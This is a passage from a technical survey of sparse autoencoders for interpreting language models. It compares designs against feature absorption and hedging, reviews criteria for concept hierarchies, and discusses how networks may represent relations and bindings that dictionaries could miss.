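In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other designs, including ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, the Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures: absorption, how well a single latent detects a labelled concept, and three tests of whether a researcher can change one concept without disturbing others. An example of such a change is making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction. Their advantage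 grew with width, which matters because absorption in ordinary SAEs also grows with width.

Matryoshka training seems to reduce reconstruction quality only slightly. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, compared a Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, using a score that is 1 if the SAE leaves the model's predictions unchanged and 0 if it does as much damage as setting the activations to zero. The Matryoshka SAE scored 0.960 and the BatchTopK SAE 0.962, while their absorption rates were 0.036 and 0.191.

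### Feature hedging

In *Feature Hedging* (2025), Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features will mix correlated features in one latent. This effect, called feature hedging, comes from the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty. It gets worse as the SAE gets narrower, so it is a problem for small dictionaries that must reconstruct the input alone. One example is the single latent in *Broken Latents* that learned a parent feature plus 0.4 of each child.

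The toy frequencies used earlier show why mixing helps. The parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with its child in 5%. Suppose the inner dictionary has one latent, the full dictionary has two, and neither has bias terms. The table gives the average squared error for three versions of the general latent, with the second latent chosen to suit each.

| General latent | Error of the inner dictionary | Error of the full dictionary |
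|---|---|---|
| Absorbing: writes g, but is silent when the child is present | 0.100 | 0 |
| Clean: writes g whenever the parent is present | 0.050 | 0 |
| Hedging: writes 0.97g + 0.23s whenever the parent is present | 0.038 | 0.011 |

A single latent minimizes its error by hedging. It adds a little of the child feature whenever the parent appears, which is wrong in the 20% of inputs where the parent is alone but reduces a larger error in the 5% where both are present. The full dictionary can't completely undo this, because its second latent would have to subtract the child when the parent is alone and add it when both are present. Training a nested dictionary therefore encourages hedging, even though it discourages absorption.

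Absorption and hedging distort the general latent in opposite ways. Absorption adds a negative amount of the child feature to the latent's encoder direction (g − δs in the proof described earlier), which turns the latent off when the child is present. Hedging adds a positive amount. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose weighting the loss of each nested dictionary separately to balance the two effects.

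If the inner dictionary's error in the example counts w times as much as the full one's, the best direction for the general latent contains 0.12 of the child at w = 1 and 0.05 at w = 0.25, compared with 0.23 when only the inner dictionary's error counts. But the error added by absorption also falls, from 1 to w for each joint occurrence, so complete absorption lowers the loss again once w drops below λ. An L1 penalty makes the two effects harder to balance, because the extra error from partial absorption grows with δ², while the reduction in the penalty grows roughly in proportion to δ. A small amount of absorption therefore lowers the loss at any weight.

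In this example, a wide range of w avoids absorption while keeping hedging low. A λ of 0.02, for instance, would allow a w of 0.05, with almost no hedging. But a language model has thousands of hierarchies with different frequencies, and one set of weights has to work for all of them. A TopK SAE also has no λ to compare with w, because absorption instead frees a place among the k active latents, and how useful that place is varies from token to token.

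### Matching pursuit

An ordinary SAE computes all its latents from the activation in one step. A matching-pursuit SAE, which Costa, Fel and colleagues proposed in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), chooses them one after another. It starts with the whole activation as the residual r, finds the latent whose direction d has the largest inner product with r, gives it that value, and subtracts its contribution:

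r ← r − (d·r)d

It then repeats the search on the residual, which is perpendicular to the direction just used, so the next latent describes something the last one did not. Ideally, the first latent captures the general concept and later ones capture the details.

Cao and colleagues trained matching-pursuit, TopK, Matryoshka and Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. The matching-pursuit SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error, but they did significantly worse than even the TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting, and their latents got lower interpretability scores as L0 rose.

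The selection rule may explain the absorption. Suppose the dictionary contains the general latent g and the compound latent (g + s)/√2. On "short", the inner products are 1 for the general latent and 1.41 for the compound, so the SAE selects the compound first. This leaves no residual, so the general latent never fires. On other S words, the general latent has the larger inner product, 1 against 0.71, and again leaves no residual. The absorbing dictionary therefore needs one step for every input, while the clean one needs two for "short".

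In the four-feature toy model, tied weights prevented absorption because a compound latent would also have fired when the parent occurred alone. Matching-pursuit SAEs also have tied weights, but they subtract the first latent's contribution, which stops the compound latent from firing in that case and so removes the protection against absorption. Costa and colleagues did recover a hierarchy on synthetic data with correlated features, where standard and Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct the input. The order of selection can therefore help under some conditions, but the GPT-2 results suggest that ordinary text does not meet them.

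### Consistency across samples

Most sparsity penalties apply to one token at a time, so L0 and L1 are the same whether one latent fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens or two latents fire at strength 1 on 50 tokens each. Jin and colleagues designed C²R (Cross-sample Consistency Regularization) to distinguish these cases. It uses the square root of the sum of each latent's squared activations over a batch, written ‖Z_i‖. This norm is 10 for the single latent and 7.07 for each of the two latents, or 14.1 in total, so the penalty is higher when a feature is split.

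Applied to every pair, this would also merge unrelated features. C²R therefore compares each latent i only with the latent j whose decoder direction is most similar to its own, and multiplies the norms by the square of that similarity, ρ:

C²R penalty = average over i of ρ_ij² (‖Z_i‖ + ‖Z_j‖)

Negative similarities count as zero. In a batch of 100 inputs with the toy frequencies, 20 contain the parent alone and five contain both features. The clean pair has norms of 5 and 2.24, but its decoder directions are perpendicular, so the penalty is zero. The absorbing pair has norms of 4.47 and 3.16 and a similarity of 0.71, which gives a penalty of 0.5 × 7.63 = 3.8. The norms sum to 7.24 for the clean pair and 7.63 for the absorbing pair, so nearly all of the difference in penalty comes from the similarity of the decoder directions.

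C²R is therefore closely related to OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalizes similar decoder directions regardless of how often the latents fire. Jin and colleagues trained C²R, OrtSAE, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The table gives averages over five random seeds and, for absorption, the standard errors or deviations as reported. The KL score is the reconstruction measure described above.

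| Method | Absorption | KL score | Latents per first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.9621 | 1.10 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.9615 | 1.06 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.9628 | 1.04 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.9597 | 1.07 |

C²R cuts absorption to about a third without worsening reconstruction. Its lead over OrtSAE is smaller than the reported spread of either method. Jin and colleagues write that C²R had the lowest absorption in this comparison, but Matryoshka has the lowest in their own figures. They also report that C²R had the lowest absorption on two larger models, which are Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B according to the conference summary of their work.

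They describe C²R as having a theoretical guarantee, which holds under a condition. Let α run from 0 for a clean pair to 1 for complete absorption. The sum of norms rises with α only when

α ≥ 1/(√(A/B) + 1),

where A is the total squared activation of the parent on inputs without the child, and B is the child's own total. In the toy data, A/B is 20/5 = 4, so the threshold is a third, and below it the sum of norms falls as absorption increases. In the 4,555 absorption pairs that Jin and colleagues checked, the median ratio was about 82, which puts the threshold at 0.10. The condition held for 88.1% of the pairs. The guarantee is therefore against severe absorption, and it says little about mild cases.

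The similarity weight can also leave absorption almost unpenalized. Latent 1085, which absorbs the first letter of "short", had a similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. If its similarity to the general latent were about the same, ρ² would be 0.014 and the penalty would barely apply. The most similar latent might also be one for another short word instead of the one for the letter. Jin and colleagues found that removing the weight strongly reduced absorption but damaged reconstruction.

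### Explicit parents

Matryoshka SAEs and C²R never record which latent is whose parent. Cao and colleagues build the links into the SAE. In their Tree SAE, latents are arranged in levels, and each latent below the top may have one parent from a higher level. A child's activation counts only if its parent is active:

f*_child = f_child if f*_parent > 0, and 0 otherwise.

When a child latent has the right parent, the SAE can no longer reduce the number of active latents by turning off the parent and keeping the child on, because the gate would turn off the child too. The loss also adds up the reconstruction errors after each level, as in a Matryoshka SAE, so the upper levels must be useful without the lower ones. But the gate applies only between linked latents, so a latent for "short" with a different parent, or none, can still absorb the first-letter feature.

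In the Tree SAE, the links between parent and child latents change during training. Cao and colleagues give each parent a capacity, the total error on inputs where it fires, and assign children to parents so that the smallest capacity per child is as large as possible. For example, if two parents with capacities of 60 and 20 share four children, the first gets three and the second gets one. Only children that have not fired for more than 10 million tokens move to a new parent. The Tree SAE still has many latents that never fire, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its rigid structure.

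On GPT-2 small, the Tree SAE matched Matryoshka on absorption and splitting at L0 values from 32 to 80, and reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and TopK. So a strict hierarchy doesn't have to reduce reconstruction accuracy, at least on a small model.

Cao and colleagues also show that a latent can fire whenever another does without representing a more general feature. One latent fired on about a fifth of all tokens with no evident meaning, so it counted as a parent of almost everything. Another fired on words for time, such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political words looked like its child. They therefore add a second condition: they train a probe to detect when the child fires, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to be among the five most similar to the probe. More pairs passed in Tree SAEs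 than in the other designs.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, argue that a concept may need several parents, which a tree does not allow. Their Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE) alternates between inferring a graph from the current latents and retraining the latents to fit it. It accepts a set of parents only if they usually all fire when the child does, they together account for much of what the child writes, and the child still improves the reconstruction when added to them. The set must also do better than any smaller subset of it. On synthetic data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two, AG-SAE recovered every parent set, while the Tree SAE found only two of the eight single parents.

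A second step repairs absorption directly. It splits a child's decoder direction into a component along each parent and a remainder, then moves each parent's component back to that parent. For example, a child with direction (g + s)/√2 might have an activation of 1.41 while its parent, with direction g, is inactive. The child's direction has a component of 0.71 along g, so the parent receives an activation of 0.71 × 1.41 ≈ 1, and the child keeps s with an activation of 1. The output is still g + s, but both latents are now active.

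Shen and colleagues tested a single round of this repair on a fully trained SAE. The absorption score fell from 42.1% to 28.1%, while explained variance barely changed and L0 rose by only 0.03. The method misses completely absorbed parents here, because it accepts only parents that fire with the child, and these do not. This may partly explain why two thirds of the absorption remained after one round, although later training can bring such a parent back.

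Their main comparison uses layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and includes HSAE, a method by Luo and colleagues that trains SAEs at several levels together and links each child feature to a single parent. The last column gives the share of sampled relations that passed three tests on new data: the relation predicted activations reliably, the child added something beyond its parents, and a language model judged the two descriptions to be a sensible pair of general and specific features.

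| Method | Absorption | Explained variance | L0 | Relations passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, graph added afterwards | 51.4% | 0.668 | 50.0 | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka, graph added afterwards | 12.7% | 0.680 | 50.0 | 25.4% |
| HSAE | 10.2% | 0.665 | 50.0 | 51.1% |
| AG-SAE | 9.2% | 0.670 | 50.1 | 69.6% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1% | 0.663 | 40.8 | 18.8% |

All four structured designs have far less absorption than the ordinary SAE, and their explained variance differs only slightly. Matryoshka is ahead on reconstruction here, unlike in the tests by Jin and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues. Shen and colleagues say the Tree SAE's lower L0 gives it an unfair advantage on absorption. But in earlier measurements a lower L0 went with more absorption, so it should have put the Tree SAE at a disadvantage.

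The last column needs more caution. AG-SAE should do well on the first two tests because they closely resemble the criteria it uses to build its graph and train its latents. The judgments of meaning are more independent, and there the gap is narrower. The judge found that 76.9% of AG-SAE's single-parent relations made sense, against 69.1% for the ordinary SAE and 23.3% for the Tree SAE. The Tree SAE's poor result also conflicts with what Cao and colleagues found on GPT-2 with their own test. Each group's method won on its own test, and no one seems to have run both tests on the same SAEs.

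In AG-SAE, a latent for references to an appellant in a lawsuit has three parents, which a tree could not represent. One parent is for appellate expressions, one is for forms of the word "appeal", including non-legal uses, and one is for the parties to litigation. The child fires almost exactly where the three overlap. All three parents were active on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child fired, and they were active together on 448 tokens in total. The child fired on no more than 38% of any single parent's tokens. Feature composition would produce the same pattern, and the case for keeping the child rests on its small contribution to the reconstruction, which is about 6% of the error left when nothing is reconstructed.

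### What a hierarchy should satisfy

The Tree SAE's results suggest that a low absorption score doesn't guarantee a good hierarchy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements for a good hierarchy, drawn partly from older research on taxonomies. In its running example, "tennis" is the parent of "tennis racket" and "tennis serve".

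| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each latent stands for something a person can understand |
| Hierarchical abstractness | The child is more specific than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | The children of one parent have something in common |
| Activation implication | When the child is active, so is the parent |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, the parent is usually at least as strong |
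| Frequent refinement | When the parent is active, at least one child often is too |
| Conditional correlation | The parent's activation rises with those of its children |

The activation-implication score is the probability that the parent is active, given that the child is. A low score indicates hard absorption, in which the child switches the parent off. The conditional-correlation score is the rank correlation between the parent's activation and the highest activation among its children, computed over inputs where at least one child is active. A negative score indicates soft absorption, in which the parent still fires but gets weaker as the child gets stronger.

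The partial absorption described earlier produces this pattern when the child's strength varies. In the proof's family of SAEs, the general latent has a value of x − δy, where x is the parent's strength and y is the child's. With x = 1 and δ = 0.5, the general latent fires at 0.75 when y = 0.5 and at 0.5 when y = 1.

Grandien and colleagues tested only visual data, training SAEs with about 6,000 latents on image representations from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and from Gemma 4 E2B. Gemma 4 is a language model, but they gave it images without text and recorded its activations at the image positions. For every method without built-in links, they linked a parent to a child when the parent was active in about 90% of the child's activity, weighted by strength. The graph therefore leaves out pairs with severe hard absorption, and a high activation-implication score mostly reflects how they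 built the graph.

On CLIP, an ordinary TopK SAE did fairly well at relating latents by meaning. About a third of its latents formed a graph in which children were more specific than their parents and siblings belonged together. But the activation strengths of parents and children were poorly matched, and parents often fired without any of their children. The Matryoshka SAE with nested widths had more consistent activations, but its children were no more specific than chance would predict.

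A Matryoshka design that varies the number of active latents instead of using nested widths did better. It computes the reconstruction several times, raising the number of active latents from 64 to all 6,144. Its graph contained 3,341 latents and was the only one with many links below the second level. In one example, a latent for birds linked to one for chickens, which linked to others for roosters, hens and eggs. However, about 1,700 of its latents fired together with a sibling on more than half of the inputs where either fired, so many of the finer-grained latents may be near-duplicates.

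In H-SAE, an explicitly hierarchical design by Muchane and colleagues that is distinct from HSAE, child latents reliably fired with their parents but often had no clear meaning. Parents were generally more specific than their children, the reverse of what the hierarchy requires. Matching pursuit again had the best reconstruction, with 6% of the variance unexplained against 11% for TopK, but its latents co-occurred so rarely that the CLIP graph was empty. When Grandien and colleagues linked latents by another measure, the parent was active only 12% of the time that its child was.

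Average conditional correlation was above zero for every method, but each method also had many parents with negative scores. Grandien and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka training reduces hard absorption but leaves soft absorption largely unsolved. Negative correlation is good evidence that soft absorption remains. Low activation dominance is weaker evidence, because a child latent can be stronger than its parent without any absorption if, for example, the model represents tennis weakly and the racket strongly.

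The language-model tests measure some of the same properties. Shen and colleagues require parents to fire with their children, which is similar to activation implication, and Cao and colleagues check that the directions share a meaning. The partial-absorption score in SAEBench comes closest to measuring soft absorption, but it covers only first letters and measures how much each latent contributes to representing the letter, not how the latents' strengths vary together. In the SAE that Shen and colleagues repaired, complete absorption made up 38.9 points of the original 42.1% score, so little of it was partial. Soft absorption may have more room to occur in images, since a picture can show more or less of a tennis match, while a word either starts with S or does not. The 90% rule also removed most cases of hard absorption from the image graphs before measurement, so the two sets of results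 can't show whether hard or soft absorption is more common.

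## How a network could represent relations, and what a sparse autoencoder would find

The hierarchies in the previous section link concepts that always go together, as "tennis racket" goes with "tennis". But much of what a text conveys is how particular things are arranged, which a plain sum of feature vectors can't express. If a language model represents a scene by adding a "duck" direction to a "capybara" direction, a duck perched on a capybara gets the same vector as a capybara perched on a duck. Adding a "perched on" direction doesn't help, because it would be added to both vectors.

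In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) use this example to introduce a survey of ways networks could combine feature vectors into relations. They also work out what an SAE would find in each case, though they call these arguments conjectural.

A transformer partly avoids the problem because "duck" and "capybara" are separate tokens with separate activations. The problem arises in full when one activation has to represent the whole scene, for example at the full stop that ends the sentence.

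### Three meanings of "relational"

Some researchers call a latent relational if it fires when two items stand in a certain relation. *AlignSAE* (2025) builds such latents into an SAE for GPT-2. It reserves one latent for each relation in its question set and adds a loss that pushes the correct one to dominate. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) used labels to train a dictionary on a small sentence-embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors. The ten directions labeled with the most confidence each specialized in one grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its subject. Both methods used labels, so they show that a dictionary can contain relational latents, but not that an ordinary SAE would learn them.

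Evidence from dictionaries trained without labels is weaker. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes features that fire diffusely across a prompt instead of peaking on one word, and suggests that they encode a relation or a context. But a latent for the topic of the text would also fire this way.

"Relational" can also describe a link between two latents, such as that between a parent and its child. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) treats the vector for "corgi" as the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes the breed. This kind of link is part of the dictionary, so it is the same for every text.

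Binding is the way a network records which item fills which role in a particular text. A "perched on" latent would fire whether the duck is on the capybara or the capybara is on the duck, and a duck is a bird either way, so neither relational latents nor links between latents solve the binding problem. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes "context-binding latents", which stay active over a stretch of text and whose meaning depends on the context. These may track the main idea of a passage, which is different from recording which animal is on top.

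### A matrix for each role

One way to preserve order is to transform each item differently before adding. If x is the item on top and y the item underneath, the network can represent the pair as

r = Ax + By,

where A and B are two fixed matrices. For a small example, let "duck" be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "capybara" be (0, 1, 0, 0). Let A leave a vector unchanged, and let B swap its first two numbers with its last two. The duck on the capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and the capybara on the duck is (0, 1, 1, 0).

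Later layers can recover the roles with inner products. The inner product of r with Av_i gives the strength of feature i in the item on top, and the inner product with Bv_i gives its strength in the item underneath. In the example, A times "duck" is (1, 0, 0, 0), so its inner product with r is 1 in the scene with the duck on top and 0 in the other.

A and B can also be random matrices that preserve lengths and angles. If the space has many dimensions, the transformed directions are all nearly perpendicular and the readings are approximately right, though there is more interference. In 512 dimensions, each additional active feature typically shifts a reading by about 0.04 (1/√512). Twenty of them produce a typical error of 0.20, and forty produce 0.28, which makes long lists hard to read back.

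Attention layers do something similar when they pass information from an earlier token through a matrix and add the result to the current token's activation. The comparison is loose, as Wattenberg and Viégas admit. An attention head's matrix has low rank, meaning it maps many directions to zero, so only some features get through. The outputs of different heads may also not be nearly perpendicular.

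A network can also represent nested structures by applying the same two matrices repeatedly. A phrase with parts c₁ and c₂ becomes M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, and this vector can itself be a part of a larger phrase. An item's place in the structure determines which matrices the network applies to it and in what order.

An older proposal by Smolensky multiplies the two items instead of adding them. The outer product xyᵀ is a table of every number in x times every number in y, and it differs from yxᵀ. For vectors of length n, the table has n² numbers, or 262,144 when n is 512, so a network would have to compress it to fit into one activation.

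### Relations as maps between tokens

A relation can also lie between two activations instead of inside one. In a linear relational embedding, tokens i and j are related if

t_i ≈ At_j + b,

where A and b depend only on the relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether language models retrieve facts in this way. Given "Miles Davis plays the", for example, a model predicts "trumpet". They took the activation of the subject, Miles Davis, at an intermediate layer and asked whether one linear map could turn it into the final activation from which the model reads its answer.

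For each relation, they measured how small changes in the subject's activation changed the final activation, and averaged the results over eight examples to get A and b. They scaled A up by a constant because the averages underestimated the size of the changes. They then applied the map to new subjects, using only facts the model got right, and counted how often it predicted the same first token as the model.

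In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the map's predictions matched the model's for over 60% of subjects in almost half of the 47 relations. The map worked poorly for some others, such as the one from a company to its chief executive, even though the model itself answered correctly. Adding a fixed vector b without the matrix did worse than the full map, so these relations usually involve more than a constant offset like the one between "king" and "queen". Hernandez and colleagues also ran the maps in reverse to work out how to change the activation of "Miles Davis" so that the model would answer "guitar", and such edits often produced the intended output.

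An SAE would have trouble finding a relation of this kind because it describes activations at one place, while the map describes what the model does between two layers. It might have latents for Miles Davis, jazz and trumpets without any latent for "plays the instrument". Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training a dictionary on differences between tokens instead. They cite earlier work on BERT, where the squared distance between two suitably transformed word vectors approximates the number of grammatical links between the words.

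Subtracting t_j from the equation above gives (A − I)t_j + b, where I is the identity matrix. If A is close to I, the difference is about b for every pair, and a dictionary could learn one latent for the relation. Otherwise the difference also depends on the subject. The full map worked better than a fixed offset, which is a reason for caution about expecting one latent per relation. However, Hernandez and colleagues compared activations from different layers, and tokens within one layer may behave differently.

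These maps retrieve facts that the model learned in training, but the model has to get the position of a duck in a story from the text.

### Binding by a shared tag

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) provides the best causal evidence on how models bind items in a text. Its main prompts placed two people in different places, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and ended with a question about where one of them lives. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair a shared tag, called a binding ID. The activations of Alice and France contain one tag, and those of Bob and Thailand contain another. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

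They represented each activation as the sum of a vector for the person or country and a vector for the tag. They estimated the difference between the second tag and the first by averaging over many prompts. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags and leave the countries unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA 30B, measured against the original pairs.

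| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping either set of tags reversed the model's answers, and swapping both restored them. Using random vectors in place of the tag difference left accuracy at 0.97 or higher. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families, and tags from one task worked in others. They also found a question-answering task where the model used a different method.

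Tags are probably only part of how models retrieve bound items. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. A position-based mechanism worked for entities near the beginning or end of the context but became unreliable in the middle, where the models relied on two other mechanisms with sharper signals.

An SAE trained on these activations might learn a latent for a tag, but the latent would be hard to label because the tag means "belongs with whatever else has this tag". It could mark Bob in one text and a green square in another. Tags also form a continuous space in which mixtures of tags still work as tags, so there may be no natural set of directions for an SAE to find. Wattenberg and Viégas raise the possibility that the tags in a given text are effectively random, as long as they are far enough apart.

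The swapping experiment is evidence that the tags are not completely random, at least in short and uniform prompts. If they varied randomly from one prompt to the next, their average difference would be close to zero, and adding it would have had no effect. For prompts like these, an SAE could have a latent that fires on the second item of a list, and a careful researcher could describe it. The tags may be less regular in longer texts with many overlapping pairs.

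### Echo features

If a model uses a matrix for each role, an SAE should find duplicates of its features. Suppose there are m features, each present in x with probability 1/m and, independently, in y with the same probability. Let the activation be z = x + Ay. With a random A, the directions Av₁, …, Av_m are nearly perpendicular to one another and to v₁, …, v_m. The activation is therefore a sparse sum of 2m nearly perpendicular directions that occur independently. SAEs handle this kind of data well, so a good one would learn all 2m directions.

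Yet v_i and Av_i stand for the same thing in different positions, such as "duck" on top and "duck" underneath. Wattenberg and Viégas call them echo features. Three positions would give 3m directions, and outer products could give m², one for every pair of features. With m = 10,000 features, using a matrix for two positions would give 20,000 directions, while outer products could give 100 million.

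In a list of latents, echoes would look like feature splitting, since a researcher looking for one duck latent would find two. These two would be harder to match than split latents, because their decoder directions would be nearly perpendicular. SAE stitching and C²R both identify related latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, so neither would connect an echo to its original.

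Echoes could also make the best vector for detecting a property a poor one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one:

t′_i = t_i + At_{i−1}

If v is the direction for toxic content before this layer, then after it v marks a toxic current word and Av marks a toxic previous word. If a researcher trains a probe only on the last token of each prompt, and that token is always a harmless word such as "and", the probe learns Av. It may predict very well whether toxic text follows. A probe trained on all tokens would learn something closer to v + Av.

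Suppose the researcher subtracts Av from every token to make the model's output less toxic. Let the toxicity of the next word be 0.9 times the amount of v plus 0.1 times the amount of Av (illustrative numbers). After two toxic words in a row, the toxicity is 1. Subtracting Av reduces it to 0.9, while subtracting v would reduce it to 0.1. The most effective change is a weighted mixture of the two, which the researcher would have to find by experiment because no single latent provides it.

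Several groups have reported that the best direction for predicting a behaviour differs from the best one for steering it. This is consistent with the example, but echoes aren't the only possible explanation. A probe for toxicity can learn any property that tends to accompany toxic text, including properties that don't affect what the model writes.

### Induction features and other possible echoes

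The closest thing to an echo in an ordinary SAE comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024). They trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and found hundreds of latents for induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. If "blackboard" has already appeared and the model reads "black" again, it predicts "board" by induction.

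One latent in a two-layer model fires on the second occurrence of a token if "board" followed that token the first time. Kissane and colleagues wrote a simple rule to detect such cases and compared it with the latent. Strong activations nearly always matched the rule, though weak ones included some false positives. In a million tokens, the latent did not fire on 68 cases that fitted the rule. The researchers checked all 68 by hand and found that "board" was not a sensible prediction in them, often because a stronger pattern pointed to another word.

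Such a latent is relational in the sense that it depends on how the current token relates to earlier text. It may also be an echo, as Wattenberg and Viégas suggest. The model would then have one direction for the word "board" and another for "board" copied from earlier text, linked by the same matrix that links "duck" to its copied version. This account predicts a large family of induction latents, but a model could also have learned an unrelated direction for each word.

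Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, come closer to a test. They studied three language models and three embedding models, using sentences like "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For the language models, they took the activation at the full stop. They modelled each activation as a sum of outer products, one for each word and its grammatical role, followed by a linear map. With a fixed set of roles, this is equivalent to giving each role its own matrix.

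They then trained TopK SAEs on the activations and looked for latents that matched a pair of word and role, such as "actor" as the subject. They scored each latent by the probability that it is more active on a sentence that contains the pair than on one that doesn't, so a latent whose activation didn't depend on the pair would score 50%.

| Models | TopK SAE | SAE built from the outer-product model |
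|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 94% to 98% | 95% to 99.9% |
| Three embedding models | 73% to 93% | 99.5% to 99.98% |

Zhang and McCoy calculated the weights of the SAEs in the last column from the fitted outer-product model instead of training them, with one latent for each combination of word and role. These SAEs explained 92% to 99% of the variance, so a dictionary with separate latents for "actor" as subject and "actor" as object describes these activations well. TopK SAEs learn something close to this dictionary without labels.

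This supports the prediction that one word gets several latents, but a shared matrix needs more evidence. When changing the models' activations, Zhang and McCoy used 128 numbers for each word and four for each role. With only 82 words and three roles, a formula of that size could give every word-role pair its own unrelated vector. In an exploratory test, however, they report that the formula also worked for pairs they had left out of its training. Unrelated vectors would not allow that, so this test is better evidence of shared structure than the close fit is. All these results come from one rigid sentence pattern, in which the possible roles are known in advance.

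For an ordinary SAE, Wattenberg and Viégas propose looking for a single linear map that pairs up many of its latents. The test would have to include pairs not used to fit the map, because an n × n matrix can send any n linearly independent directions to any n others.

### Relational dark matter

Wattenberg and Viégas use "dark matter" to mean information that a model represents but dictionary learning would systematically miss. Binding tags are one candidate, because even if an SAE found a direction for one, that direction might have no meaning a person could state. Linear maps between tokens are another, because the relation need not appear in any single activation.

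Outer products could hide information in a third way, by spreading it over so many combinations that each one is rare. Suppose the features "inspiring" and "architecture" each occur on one token in a thousand. If they are independent, they occur together on one token in a million. An SAE trained on 500 million tokens would have half a million examples of each feature but only about 500 of the combination, so it might not learn a latent for "inspiring architecture".

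Common combinations might still get latents. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary had one latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general. Outer products would produce this pattern, but so would the ordinary feature composition described earlier, which needs no binding.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that SAEs also fail when familiar features occur in combinations that differ from those in training. An SAE's encoder finds its latents in one step, while classical sparse coding searches for the best combination separately for each input. They found a persistent gap between the two methods, but their experiments, which included Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, led them to attribute the problem mainly to the learned dictionary. A better search is not enough if the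 dictionary contains the wrong directions. Their result concerns which features occur together, and a model could pass such a test and still confuse who fills which role.

### Products of latents

Since outer products multiply features together, an SAE might represent relations better if its decoder could multiply too. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the ordinary encoder but add terms for pairs of latents to the decoder:

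â = b_dec + W_dec f + λ₂ Σ f_i f_j B_ij

Here B_ij is a vector that the SAE adds to its output only when latents i and j are both active, and λ₂ is a learned weight. The full version also has terms for three latents. Learning a separate vector for every pair would take too many parameters, so all pairs share a small set of directions, typically 64. In PolySAE's main example, a latent for stars and a latent for coffee are both active on "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can only sum the directions of these two latents, while PolySAE can also add a third direction for the company.

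PolySAE raised F1 by an average of about 8% over ordinary SAEs on six tasks when a single latent was used as a classifier, and its reconstruction error was similar. The gain varied widely between models. For the TopK versions, average F1 rose from 67.1% to 77.9% on GPT-2 small but only from 67.7% to 68.4% on Gemma 2 2B.

Koromilas and colleagues also argue that the pair terms capture how meanings combine, not just which latents fire together. The strength of a pair's term had a correlation of 0.06 with how often the pair occurred, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents. The comparison is uneven, because covariance measures how latents fire together, while the strength of a pair term depends on learned weights. A low correlation with frequency also doesn't show that a term is meaningful. When GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs, 12% scored above 0.9 out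 of 1 for matching the combined concept.

In a steering test on GPT-2, adding the directions of two PolySAE latents made the combined concept more likely than adding those of two ordinary SAE latents did, for 21 of 27 concepts. For example, adding the directions for Canada and oil led the model to write about the Keystone XL pipeline. The test used only the two latents' individual decoder directions and left out the pair term, so the result suggests that PolySAE learns better individual directions but doesn't show whether the pair term helps.

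The products also cannot distinguish a duck on top of a capybara from a capybara on top of a duck. Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so a "duck" latent times a "capybara" latent has the same value in both scenes. To tell them apart, PolySAE would still need separate latents for a duck on top and a duck underneath.

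## Semantic and factual relations traced through sparse autoencoder features

Some relations hold in every text, such as a beagle being a dog or Paris being in France, unlike whether a duck is on top of a capybara, which depends on the text. A language model can learn these stable relations in training. Researchers can test whether an SAE has latents for them because a dictionary or an atlas supplies the correct labels.

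### Relations between words

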